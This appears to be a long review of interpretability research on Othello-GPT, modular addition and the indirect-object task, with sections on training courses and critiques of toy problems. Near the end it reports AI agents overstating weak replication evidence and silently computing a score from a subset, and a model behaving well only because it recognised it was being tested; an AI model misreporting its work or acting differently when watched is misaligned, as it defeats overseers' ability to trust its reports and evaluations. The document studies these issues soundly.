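The rule is often wrong because it checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not which player owns them. The neuron therefore also fires when A4 is legal for some other reason and these discs don't flip. The model then takes more layers to work out the correct board state. The rule also covers only this one line, so the model needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere.

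Lin and colleagues then looked at how the model gets from the board to a legal move. They counted 1,036 patterns, each a line of discs that makes a move to a particular square legal. They found 610 neurons that detect patterns for a single square almost perfectly, and those in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Ablating such a neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its square by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. They may help even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

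The term "heuristics" fits the first half of this process better than the second. A move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is on the board, so a complete set of accurate pattern detectors would be equivalent to the rule for legal moves, specified for each square.

One reader of the post objected that even the first half might be an algorithm. An ordinary program that loops over the board also makes many local checks, and if a network runs them all at once, the loop is no longer visible. The question would then be whether a short description could generate all the rules, a possibility Lin and colleagues did not rule out.

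Another comment pointed out that a transformer may have to work out the board from the move list again at every turn. Othello-GPT finishes computing each board only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next position can't access those results.

### How many neurons follow simple rules?

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart that predicts how active the neuron will be from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped.

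In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Some of the others may follow rules too long for these trees. For example, a move that traps three discs depends on five squares. Other neurons may work only in groups, or carry out computations that rules of this kind can't describe.

The researchers then replaced the activations of the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they used average activations instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

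Singh and colleagues used a finer test to check whether neurons affect the particular moves that their trees describe. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons that matched one line, then compared the effect on boards where only that line made the move legal with the effect on boards where only the other did.

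| Effect of the ablation | All 60 squares, matching line | All 60 squares, other line | 48 outer squares, matching line | 48 outer squares, other line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where the move falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

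Singh and colleagues summarise the effect as five to ten times stronger for the matching line, but this holds only for the stricter measures on the outer squares. The average fall in probability is about twice as large. The neurons contribute to the moves their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so other parts of the model must perform some of the same computation.

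### How much of a probe's accuracy counts?

A probe can score well on Othello without any information about flips, because many discs still belong to the player who placed them. Garg therefore measures each score between a floor, the accuracy possible from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy possible from the whole input:

share of the gap recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

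In Othello the ceiling is 100%, since the moves determine the board. The most demanding floor is the roughly 80% that Garg's classifiers reached without computing any flips. Only accuracy above this no-flip baseline is evidence that the model tracks changes of ownership. Garg also tried two baselines with less information. The last three columns give the share of the gap that each probe recovered:

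| What the baseline knows | Baseline accuracy | Linear colour probe (74.5% accurate) | Nonlinear colour probe (89.2%) | Linear "mine"/"yours" probe (98.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's position | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Recent moves as well | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Who placed each disc, and when, as well | 80–81% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The linear colour probe beats only the two weaker baselines, so its accuracy is not evidence of tracking. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers almost the whole gap whichever baseline Garg uses. This result supports Nanda and colleagues' account much more strongly than the raw score of 98.6% does.

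The 45% for the nonlinear colour probe probably understates how well such probes can perform. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Their best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which, against a similar baseline, would recover about nine-tenths of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy.

A baseline that used rough rules to guess which discs had flipped would score higher than 80% and leave a smaller gap. Garg's result therefore shows that the activations contain the effects of flips, but it doesn't show whether the model computes them by exact or approximate rules.

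### Other networks and other rules

Most of this work used one released network, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The error rates were 7.6% to 16.6% with 2 million games and 23.7% to 41.5% with 20,000. Starting with a model already trained on ordinary text often made the results worse. Models with different architectures can therefore learn to choose legal moves, but they need many games to do so reliably.

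When Yuan and Søgaard asked the models for two moves at a time, error rates after full training rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They also compared the models' internal activations by learning a linear map from one model's final layer to another's. When they learned the map from matched positions in random games, the mapped activations had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.93 with the other model's activations. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence of a shared board representation than probes provide.

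However, this comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Two models could also have similar activations because both represent something simpler, such as the move number. The low error rates after full training are better evidence that the original result generalises.

*MetaOthello* asks what happens when one model learns two games. The researchers paired ordinary Othello with three variants:

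- **Outer flips:** only the outermost two trapped discs change colour.
- **Deletion:** trapped discs leave the board, and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs.
- **Scrambled names:** the rules stay the same, but each square has a different token.

In each case the model learned largely the same representation of the board for both games. Editing that representation with the other game's probe directions worked nearly as well as using the right game's. For the scrambled game, the two sets of directions at first looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to align with the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the researchers did the same with random directions.

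A shared board creates a problem when the same move list is legal in both games but leads to different positions. In the model that learned the outer-flip variant, the fourth layer's MLP marks the squares where the two boards differ, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on. To test this circuit, the researchers measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the variant. The ordinary Othello moves normally received 48% of this probability. Steering the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised their share to 68%, and steering it towards the variant cut it to 1%.

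With the deletion variant, random games rarely remain legal under both sets of rules for more than about ten moves. On longer sequences that are legal under both, probes read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. The model seems to settle on one game early instead of tracking both. The researchers tested only one size of network and only pairs of games in equal proportions.

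### Can the activations reveal an illegal move?

Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT play 1,000 games, sampling each move from the model's predicted probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 11.5% of the games. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate for its top choice, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move and each game has almost 60 sampled moves.

The researchers then inserted illegal moves into legal games and recorded the activations at those moves. They separated the illegal moves into three types: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip for either player, and playing a move that would have been legal only for the opponent. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe, which also classified the type of error, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

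They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and treats an unusually small shift as a sign of an error. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. Applying it to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. At its best threshold, the original version caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

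These results show that the activations contain information about several of the game's rules, not just the positions of the discs. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this information. The researchers tested the probes and detector on errors they had inserted, so both may work less well on the model's own mistakes.

### Tests beyond the next legal move

A model can choose legal moves without tracking the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal if its column isn't full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move will be legal more than 99% of the time.

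They therefore test whole continuations of a game. Their compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two boards and checks whether the model picks out the continuations that are legal from one board but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of true distinctions that the model makes.

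Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to both of Li and colleagues' original models:

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games passed almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed. The compression test may be too strict for the second model. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%, so the model could fail by giving a weak but legal move a probability of 2% after one opening and 0.5% after another that led to the same position. The order of moves might also give the model a clue about how the players will continue.

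A second experiment avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves. The researchers let each model play, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of its moves, the championship model completed 66% of its games without an illegal move, and when they replaced 10%, it completed 5%. The model trained on random games completed at least 97% at every replacement rate they tried. It did almost as well when the replacement was the legal move to which it had assigned the lowest probability.

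The compression test has one gap, which is that the paired move sequences mostly differ in their first few moves, although the continuations run to the end of the game. Vafa and colleagues found matching boards by simulating 1,000 random games, and such games rarely reach the same position after the opening.

The result for random games shows that a model relying on heuristics can behave consistently without one neat algorithm. Othello-GPT's rules are local and often wrong individually, but together they make the model treat different move sequences that reach the same board almost identically. Passing the compression test for Othello doesn't guarantee that transformers will be this consistent in other settings. A transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on random routes through Manhattan almost always predicted a legal turn and distinguished different locations well, but it passed the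 test only half the time.

### Using the board to score sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models have no list of the features a good autoencoder should find. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a 2024 forum post, complains that people mostly compared methods by looking at examples and giving "a gut reaction" to how interpretable the features seemed.

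Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, evaluated autoencoders on models trained on Othello and chess. In these games, a program can list true statements about each position, such as "there is a knight on F3", and check whether the autoencoder's features match them. One of their scores, coverage, measures how well individual features match these statements. Another measures how accurately the features together reconstruct the board.

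Karvonen and colleagues also introduced p-annealing, a training method that gradually changes the penalty that keeps most features inactive. It improved the new scores and older ones that need no answer key. The board scores can also show differences that simpler measures miss. When Cao and colleagues used this scoring system to compare eight types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features, the board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

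The answer key contains only the features researchers think to include. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond to whole lines of discs, and an autoencoder feature of this kind would not match any single square well. An autoencoder that found "mine" and "yours" would also score lower against a key based on black and white discs.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 UCLA thesis on six-by-six Othello, uses decision trees to compare each feature with combinations of game facts. This method can recognize more complicated features, but researchers still have to choose which facts to include.

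### Present, used and coherent

Claims that Othello-GPT has a "world model" often combine three ideas that need different evidence. The first is that the activations contain information about the board. The evidence for this is very strong for the model trained on random games, since a linear probe far outperforms the no-flip baseline. Singh and colleagues also removed the directions that their probe used for each square and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so there was no second linear copy of the board to find.

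The second claim is that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves. The editing experiments support this well, because changing the represented board changes the moves as expected, even for impossible positions. They don't show that the model relies only on the board, and towards the end of the game it may often use simpler rules. The first claim also doesn't guarantee the second, since Hazineh and colleagues could read much of the board from one-layer models that did not appear to use it.

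The third claim is that the network has a coherent model of the game, treating the same position in the same way however it arose. This is nearly true of the network trained on random games. It is not true of the one trained on championship games, even though that network did well on the older tests of legal moves and board probes.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* defines it as a representation from which one can reconstruct the game state, which is close to the first claim. Vafa and colleagues require the model to allow exactly the right continuations, which is a strict version of the third. Researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of the championship model and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

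## Do these exercises build research skill?

A learner who finishes the exercises on all three tasks has trained probes, patched activations, deleted frequencies and reproduced published results. Research also requires choosing what to study and noticing when a convincing result is wrong, and both skills are harder to practise on a solved problem.

### Fast and slow skills

In his 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether you used them well. A coding mistake often shows up within minutes, but a researcher may need months to learn that a problem was a poor choice. Nanda recommends practising the skills with quick feedback first and avoiding the need for the others, for example by extending a published paper instead of inventing a project. He suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of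 one to five days each.

The first two columns below follow Nanda's scheme, and the third applies it to exercises with known answers:

| Skill | Time until useful feedback | Practice in a worked exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, running and debugging an experiment | minutes to hours | plenty, with published numbers to compare against |
| Interpreting a single result | minutes to hours | plenty, though the explanation is often on the same page |
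| Judging whether results support a claim | days | some, if the learner commits to an answer before reading the solution |
| Spotting a subtly misleading result | weeks | little, beyond studying other people's mistakes |
| Choosing the next experiment, or dropping a failing project | weeks | almost none, because the exercises come in a fixed order |
| Finding a good research problem | months | none |

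The three tasks call for different kinds of judgement. In modular addition, the researcher has to find an arrangement of the data that makes the pattern visible. In indirect object identification, they have to choose the contrast sentence, and in Othello, they have to choose the probe's labels and a fair baseline. But course instructions usually specify these choices. A student who is given the labels "mine" and "yours" practises training a probe, but not choosing the labels that made it work.

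Learners can recover some of this practice by stopping before they read how a puzzle was solved. Someone who knows only that linear probes fail to read black and white discs faces the same puzzle Nanda did, and can try to explain it before reading on. Nanda recommends doing this with papers in general, by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then checking the predictions against the paper. This works less well for famous results, because many learners already know them.

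### What ARENA's surveys measured

The best available measurements come from ARENA, which surveys its participants before the course and again on the last day. They rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The figures below are averages for the interpretability week in the two cohorts of 2026, which ARENA taught in January and ARENA in June:

| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
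|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Confidence in mechanistic interpretability overall | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's material alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

In both cohorts, confidence in finding circuits rose more than confidence in the field as a whole. This fits Nanda's scheme, since people can learn a procedure in a week but need longer to learn when it is worth using.

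ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. The estimate fell in June, after 3.5 and 3.2 weeks in the previous two cohorts. Several June participants said that they or others had got only about halfway through the material, which may explain part of the drop. The estimates assume that people would have kept going alone. One June participant thought the main benefit was that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

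All these figures are self-reported, and people who have just enjoyed a course may overrate what they learned. Beginners may also misjudge their starting point because they don't yet know what finding a circuit involves. To check for this, ARENA asked participants at the end whether their first ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In January, participants were split roughly equally among the three answers. In June, most chose "about right". These answers give no sign of a large error in the starting scores, but they don't test the final ones.

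The participants were also far from typical beginners. About 370 people applied for 30 places in January and 571 applied in June, and ARENA selected participants with a coding test and interviews. Twelve of the 26 people in the June figures had a doctorate or were working on one. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much similar people would have learned alone in the same time. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a natural group to follow.

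The scores are also hard to connect to the three tasks. The week's listed topics include building a transformer, TransformerLens, induction heads, indirect object identification, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and several others, but not modular addition or Othello. The surveys are therefore at best evidence about indirect object identification when it is taught alongside many other topics.

ARENA's 2023 cohort gave the interpretability section a median rating of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. These ratings show that participants liked the material but don't measure how much they improved. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted better measures for later rounds and proposed grading final projects on depth of understanding, originality, clarity, replicability and coding practice. Three years later, ARENA's impact reports still rely mainly on surveys.

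The course's final projects come closest to testing the slower skills. O'Rourke and McDougall singled out four from 2023, on a maze-solving network that pursued the wrong goal, the flow of information through language models, prompts that make chatbots adopt harmful personas, and probes for truthfulness. None was about the three starter tasks, so at least some participants could apply what they had learned to other problems, mostly with help from mentors. Twelve of the 15 respondents agreed that their project had given them a clearer idea of independent research and left them better prepared for it.

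Job outcomes are weaker evidence. Six of the June participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured the offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two as a direct result of attending. In January, four were in hiring processes, one because of ARENA. Soon after the 2023 course, OpenAI hired one participant and another reached the final rounds at DeepMind. These are good results, but ARENA selects people who would have had good prospects anyway, and the course also gives them contacts, career talks and at least four weeks among AI safety researchers.

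### One learner's replication

Balcells (2024) reports in *Grokking Modular Addition* that he found the modular addition section of the ARENA course harder than the rest. He had already gone through most of the material with a group at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, and worked on this section with another member, Régis Schiavi.

The hardest idea was how to look at the data. Running every possible input through the network gives each neuron a list of 12,769 activations. Balcells rearranged each list into a 113 × 113 grid, with the first number in the sum along one side and the second along the other, and regular waves appeared. It was also counterintuitive to follow one coordinate of the embedding across all 113 numbers instead of looking at all the coordinates of one number.

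Balcells then tested whether the network needed anything besides the key frequencies. Keeping only each neuron's own frequency, while leaving the neurons that fitted less well unchanged, lowered the loss slightly, from 0.00000020 to 0.00000019. Keeping only the parts of the logits that match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) lowered it to about 0.000000001. Balcells noted that the first result did not prove the explanation, but that a rise in the loss would have counted against it. The exercise gave Balcells practice in this kind of judgement, which Nanda places among the skills with feedback in days.

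Elsewhere, Balcells had to rely on the course. The course material describes its own argument for how ReLU produces products as "handwavey", and Balcells accepted it without fully understanding it. The course also supplied the trained network and most of the code for studying its training. For the conclusions, Balcells drew heavily on Nanda's discussion.

The final formula in the write-up contains a sign error. It gives the score for a candidate answer c as

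cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) − sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

but the minus should be a plus. With the minus, the highest-scoring answer to 100 + 50 would be 76 instead of 37. Balcells still reached the right conclusion, because it was already known and none of the code used this formula. On an unsolved problem, the same slip could have led to a wrong explanation or a prediction that failed for no obvious reason.

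This is one account by someone who finished and enjoyed the work. People who give up on an exercise rarely write about it, so published accounts probably make the experience look better than it usually is.

### From a solved problem to a new one

Nanda has warned that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer real language model than the modular addition network. Balcells began by running every possible input, which is impractical with a language model because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs. The indirect object identification task is better preparation because it uses a real language model, but the learner still starts with a task that someone else has isolated and shown to be explainable.

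Nanda's process for selecting people to mentor shows the difference between replication and research. For a round of MATS in 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two extra hours for a summary. The ideal application would teach him something new by proposing a hypothesis and collecting evidence for and against it. A flawless reproduction of the name-task circuit would not teach him anything new. Applicants could choose from a long list of suggested problems, but they had to decide which experiments were worth the time.

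They could also spend as long as they liked learning beforehand, and worked exercises are useful for that. Five of the eight people in one of Nanda's 2025 groups had started with little interpretability experience, so it does not seem necessary to spend a long time practising on solved problems first. But all eight had passed a demanding selection process, and they then had a mentor to help them choose problems and drop bad ones.

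McDougall is the clearest example of someone who went from one of these tasks to publishing new research on it. After turning the indirect object identification paper into exercises, he co-wrote the 2023 paper that explained head 10.7. Reproducing the circuit probably helped, but so did months of teaching it and working with experienced researchers.

MATS lists Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' paper on group operations among the work of its summer 2024 programme, and Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues' report on Othello-GPT's rules also came from MATS. Both extend the starter tasks with original work. But MATS accepts both beginners and people who have already published in the field, so these papers are not evidence that a first project usually leads to publication.

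### What does replication teach when an AI can write the code?

Nanda considers AI assistants a core part of writing code for research, but for exercises like ARENA's, he tells learners to write the code themselves first and use a chatbot only as a tutor, without pasting in its code. If an AI wrote most of the code for a key result, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case the first version contains a hidden mistake.

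Experiments in other subjects mostly support this distinction. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 people did coding tasks with an AI assistant and 26 did them without one. The AI group scored higher on the tasks, 89% against 69%, but did worse on a quiz about the material, both immediately afterwards and later. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. The lower overall quiz scores are more worrying than the forgotten lines, because people can be expected to remember less of what they didn't write.

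*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), however, describes two randomised trials that reached opposite conclusions. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised people's scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

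In both trials, people who used the assistant to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as motivation. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study also found that people did worse alone than their performance with AI would have predicted, which suggests that a working notebook is no longer good evidence of what a learner can do.

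Another problem with the name task is that AI models can already give the answer from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, about the circuit. Without running any experiments, it listed the main classes and their heads almost correctly, but it put two extra heads, 1.4 and 2.2, among the duplicate-token heads. A learner who asks such a model for help with head 9.9 may be told that it is a name mover before looking at any attention patterns.

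Haklay and colleagues also gave the model tools much like those in the exercises, including attention patterns and activation patching, and had it work out what each component does in six published circuits. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but some differed, even for the name task. When the researchers heavily scrambled its experimental results, its answers on the name task got much worse, so it was not relying on memory alone.

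Flaws in the published explanations probably caused some of the disagreements. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in a small Pythia model a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A learner could do this kind of check in an afternoon and would learn more from it than from reproducing the label on the original sentences.

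AI agents also make mistakes that a learner can practise catching. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an agent replicate the name-task research. The agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong name on average. Wang and colleagues' circuit had kept 87%. Someone who had worked through the original result would know roughly what number to expect and see at once that something was wrong. In another replication, the agent calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so in its report.

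Checking is becoming easier to automate too. Bai and colleagues built a second AI system to review 30 interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading their reports. It found 67 of the 87 faults that human experts had identified, including the −4.2% result, and another 51 that the experts had missed. Some of the 20 it missed required judging what a result measured. Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes and catch more of them, so we can't assume that judging evidence will remain a human job.

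For now, learners can still get a lot from replication if they write down the result they expect before each experiment and explain any difference afterwards, even if an AI assistant wrote the code. It also helps to change something, such as the model or the contrast sentence, so that neither the learner nor the assistant can look up the answer. Nanda still suggests replicating and extending a paper as a first project. Coding with AI agents was among the most frequent requests for new material from ARENA's June 2026 participants.

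## Did the field stay with these tasks too long?

A task can still be good practice for beginners after it stops producing useful research. Critics say researchers kept working on tasks like these well past that point, and that the tasks were too easy to begin with.

The strongest argument that the field stayed with these tasks too long is as follows. People who work on AI safety want interpretability to reveal unexpected problems in large AI systems. But a programmer can easily write a short program that adds modulo 113, drops a repeated name or lists the legal moves in Othello, so researchers knew what a solution could look like before they examined the models. They also picked the tasks themselves, and explained them with expert labour that nobody could repeat for every ability of a large model. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that the same methods would work on a behaviour that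 nobody knows how to program. Each solved task then suggested easy variations, which kept newcomers busy with models that nobody uses.

### Two critiques

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made most of this argument in a series of forum posts in early 2023. Casper argued that if a person can easily write down the mechanism, the problem doesn't need a neural network. Failures in advanced systems are unlikely to have such simple causes.

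Casper also objected that the papers gave little reason for their choice of task. Researchers who try several tasks and publish the one that works will make their methods look better than they are. The reason Wang and colleagues gave supports his complaint, since they chose the name task partly because its algorithm is easy to understand.

Someone who searches for a high-scoring circuit could end up with a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Casper pointed to a similar case, an earlier experiment in which researchers made a network perform a task just by deleting the weights that didn't help.

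Casper praised Wang and colleagues' ablation tests and wrote that Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their network worked. He wanted exploratory work on toy problems to continue without taking up most of the field's effort, and he wanted researchers to show that their methods could help engineers find real faults. In a blunter comment, posted as scasper, he blamed the AI safety community's misunderstanding of its own subject for "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

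Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that later helped with real ones. Another thought toy problems were a good place to try out immature methods, since researchers can discard the ones that don't scale. A third thought Casper was asking too much by wanting full automation, and that human labour is acceptable as long as the amount needed grows much more slowly than the network.

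Casper also set two puzzles so that researchers would have to explain networks whose tasks they had not chosen. Each was a small network trained on labels from a hidden rule, and the goal was to recover the rule. One network classified images of handwritten digits, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Casper reported in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, with reservations about the second, that other researchers had solved both. They explained how the transformer worked but did not find the rule behind its labels. These solutions weaken the charge of cherry-picking, but both networks were tiny.

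Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the whole field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), without mentioning any of the three tasks. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. If a paragraph could explain a model whose weights fill terabytes, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They add that short explanations leave out unusual cases, where they expect many of the risks. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

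The name task has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Remove the repeated name" is easy to remember but does not explain what the model does when both names repeat. The 26-head explanation is much longer and still leaves out the MLP layers. Modular addition has a short, accurate explanation, but the network only does what one line of code could do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change a model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues had already done something similar with Othello when they edited the model's representation of the board without first working out how the model computes it. So the critique applies much more to the search for complete circuits than to the other work on these three tasks.

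### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda's criticism is harder to dismiss, because he did the modular addition research and helped make all three tasks popular. Within about a year of publishing the paper, he reviewed it publicly. He was proud of the work and thought its main achievement was proving that people could reverse-engineer a trained network at all, but he considered further work on algorithmic tasks "largely played out".

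He doubted more demonstrations would add much, and the techniques for finding waves were of little use on most other models. He had come to think that even small language models were better stand-ins for the advanced systems he wanted to understand. He made an exception for toy problems that capture some property of real models. He still hoped the waves would help explain how language models add, and later research showed that they do.

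In September 2025, Nanda warned newcomers about fads, by which he meant lines of research that become popular for a year or so, make some progress and run into limits. Researchers already in the field then move on, but people catching up on old papers may not notice. He wrote that he often saw newcomers working on topics he no longer thought productive.

His first two examples were toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own, and circuit-finding in the style of the name task. He gave a different reason for each. He thought researchers had already shown that they can sometimes understand toy models, and he doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real models because the tasks are so artificial.

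Nanda thought the methods for finding circuits were useful, but that researchers often had no obvious next step once they had found the heads responsible for a task. A single head often does several unrelated things, so the true mechanism tended to be more complicated than the first account, and researchers lacked the tools to investigate further. By 2025 there were also so many circuit papers that a new one had to reveal something deeper about the model. He suggested attribution graphs instead, which replace heads and neurons with parts that are easier to interpret and trace how those parts combine to produce an output.

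His third, more recent example was a fad for small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which he thought was nearing its end. He included some of his own papers in this criticism. He did not list Othello as an example, though it is also a toy setting, and he still recommends the main methods used to study it, probing and steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour).

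Nanda did not tell beginners to avoid the old tasks. He gave the warning after his advice on first projects, and said that people doing short practice projects should not worry about novelty. He listed activation patching among the essential techniques and suggested practising on a simple model such as GPT-2 small. He also recommended ARENA's exercise set 1.4.1, which teaches patching on indirect object identification.

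Three months later, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a near-complete understanding of models. One reason was a recent success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but only because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about a test with those on a prompt about a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, so the results became informative again. Nanda thought that years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to this result.

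The other reason was his team's experience with sparse autoencoders. Nanda felt that they had learned little in the first half of 2024, when they mainly measured how well autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. They learned more once they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and finds a task on current models that measures progress towards it. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything useful.

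Nanda also said that the Anthropic work would have been impossible a year earlier, because models were not yet capable enough. In 2022 researchers had few interesting behaviours to study in models whose internals they could inspect, so choosing small tasks was reasonable. The case for moving on became much stronger as models began to deceive people, recognise when they were being tested and write out their reasoning.

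Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, but thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Many readers disagreed. Hendrycks has a point, at least about algorithmic tasks, because Nanda had doubts about their research value even when he first recommended them. It was harder to predict that circuits in real language models would lead to so few further discoveries, since hardly anyone had found such a circuit before 2022.

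### What did the follow-up work change?

If people stayed with these tasks too long, the later research should consist mostly of new variants that made little difference elsewhere. This is partly true, but the three tasks have different records:

| Task | Results that changed work elsewhere | Results that mainly added cases |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | Path patching; evidence that self-repair can hide a component's importance; evidence that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method | Similar heads in other models |
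| Othello | Evidence that a linear probe can fail because of its labels; board-based scores for sparse autoencoders; stricter tests of world models | More architectures and rule changes |
| Modular addition | A lead on how language models represent numbers; evidence that two different explanations can pass similar tests | More moduli, operations and training settings |

The name task has influenced methods the most, largely because the first explanation was incomplete. Researchers found copy suppression by asking what the unexplained negative heads were for, and they learned how fragile faithfulness scores are by trying to reproduce the 87%. The original explanation of modular addition left fewer such gaps. Much of the later work on it is about why training produces waves, which helps people who study how networks learn but gives interpretability researchers few new tools.

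One researcher's reading list described the modular addition study as perhaps the only truly rigorous reverse-engineering work in the field, but added that nothing important had properly built on it. Another researcher, who had entered the field because of the paper, replied that a few other studies were comparably rigorous, including "The Clock and the Pizza". The first researcher then changed the claim to "one of the most". These comments fit the record in the table. The paper set a high standard for evidence, but few people could use its methods on other problems.

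Most of the results in the middle column date from 2022 to 2024, which suggests diminishing returns, despite exceptions such as the 2026 study that used the name task to show that apparent self-repair is often an ordinary response. We also can't tell what the same people would have found on other tasks, since studying any behaviour of a real language model might have led someone to invent path patching. Nobody has measured how much research time went into the variants.

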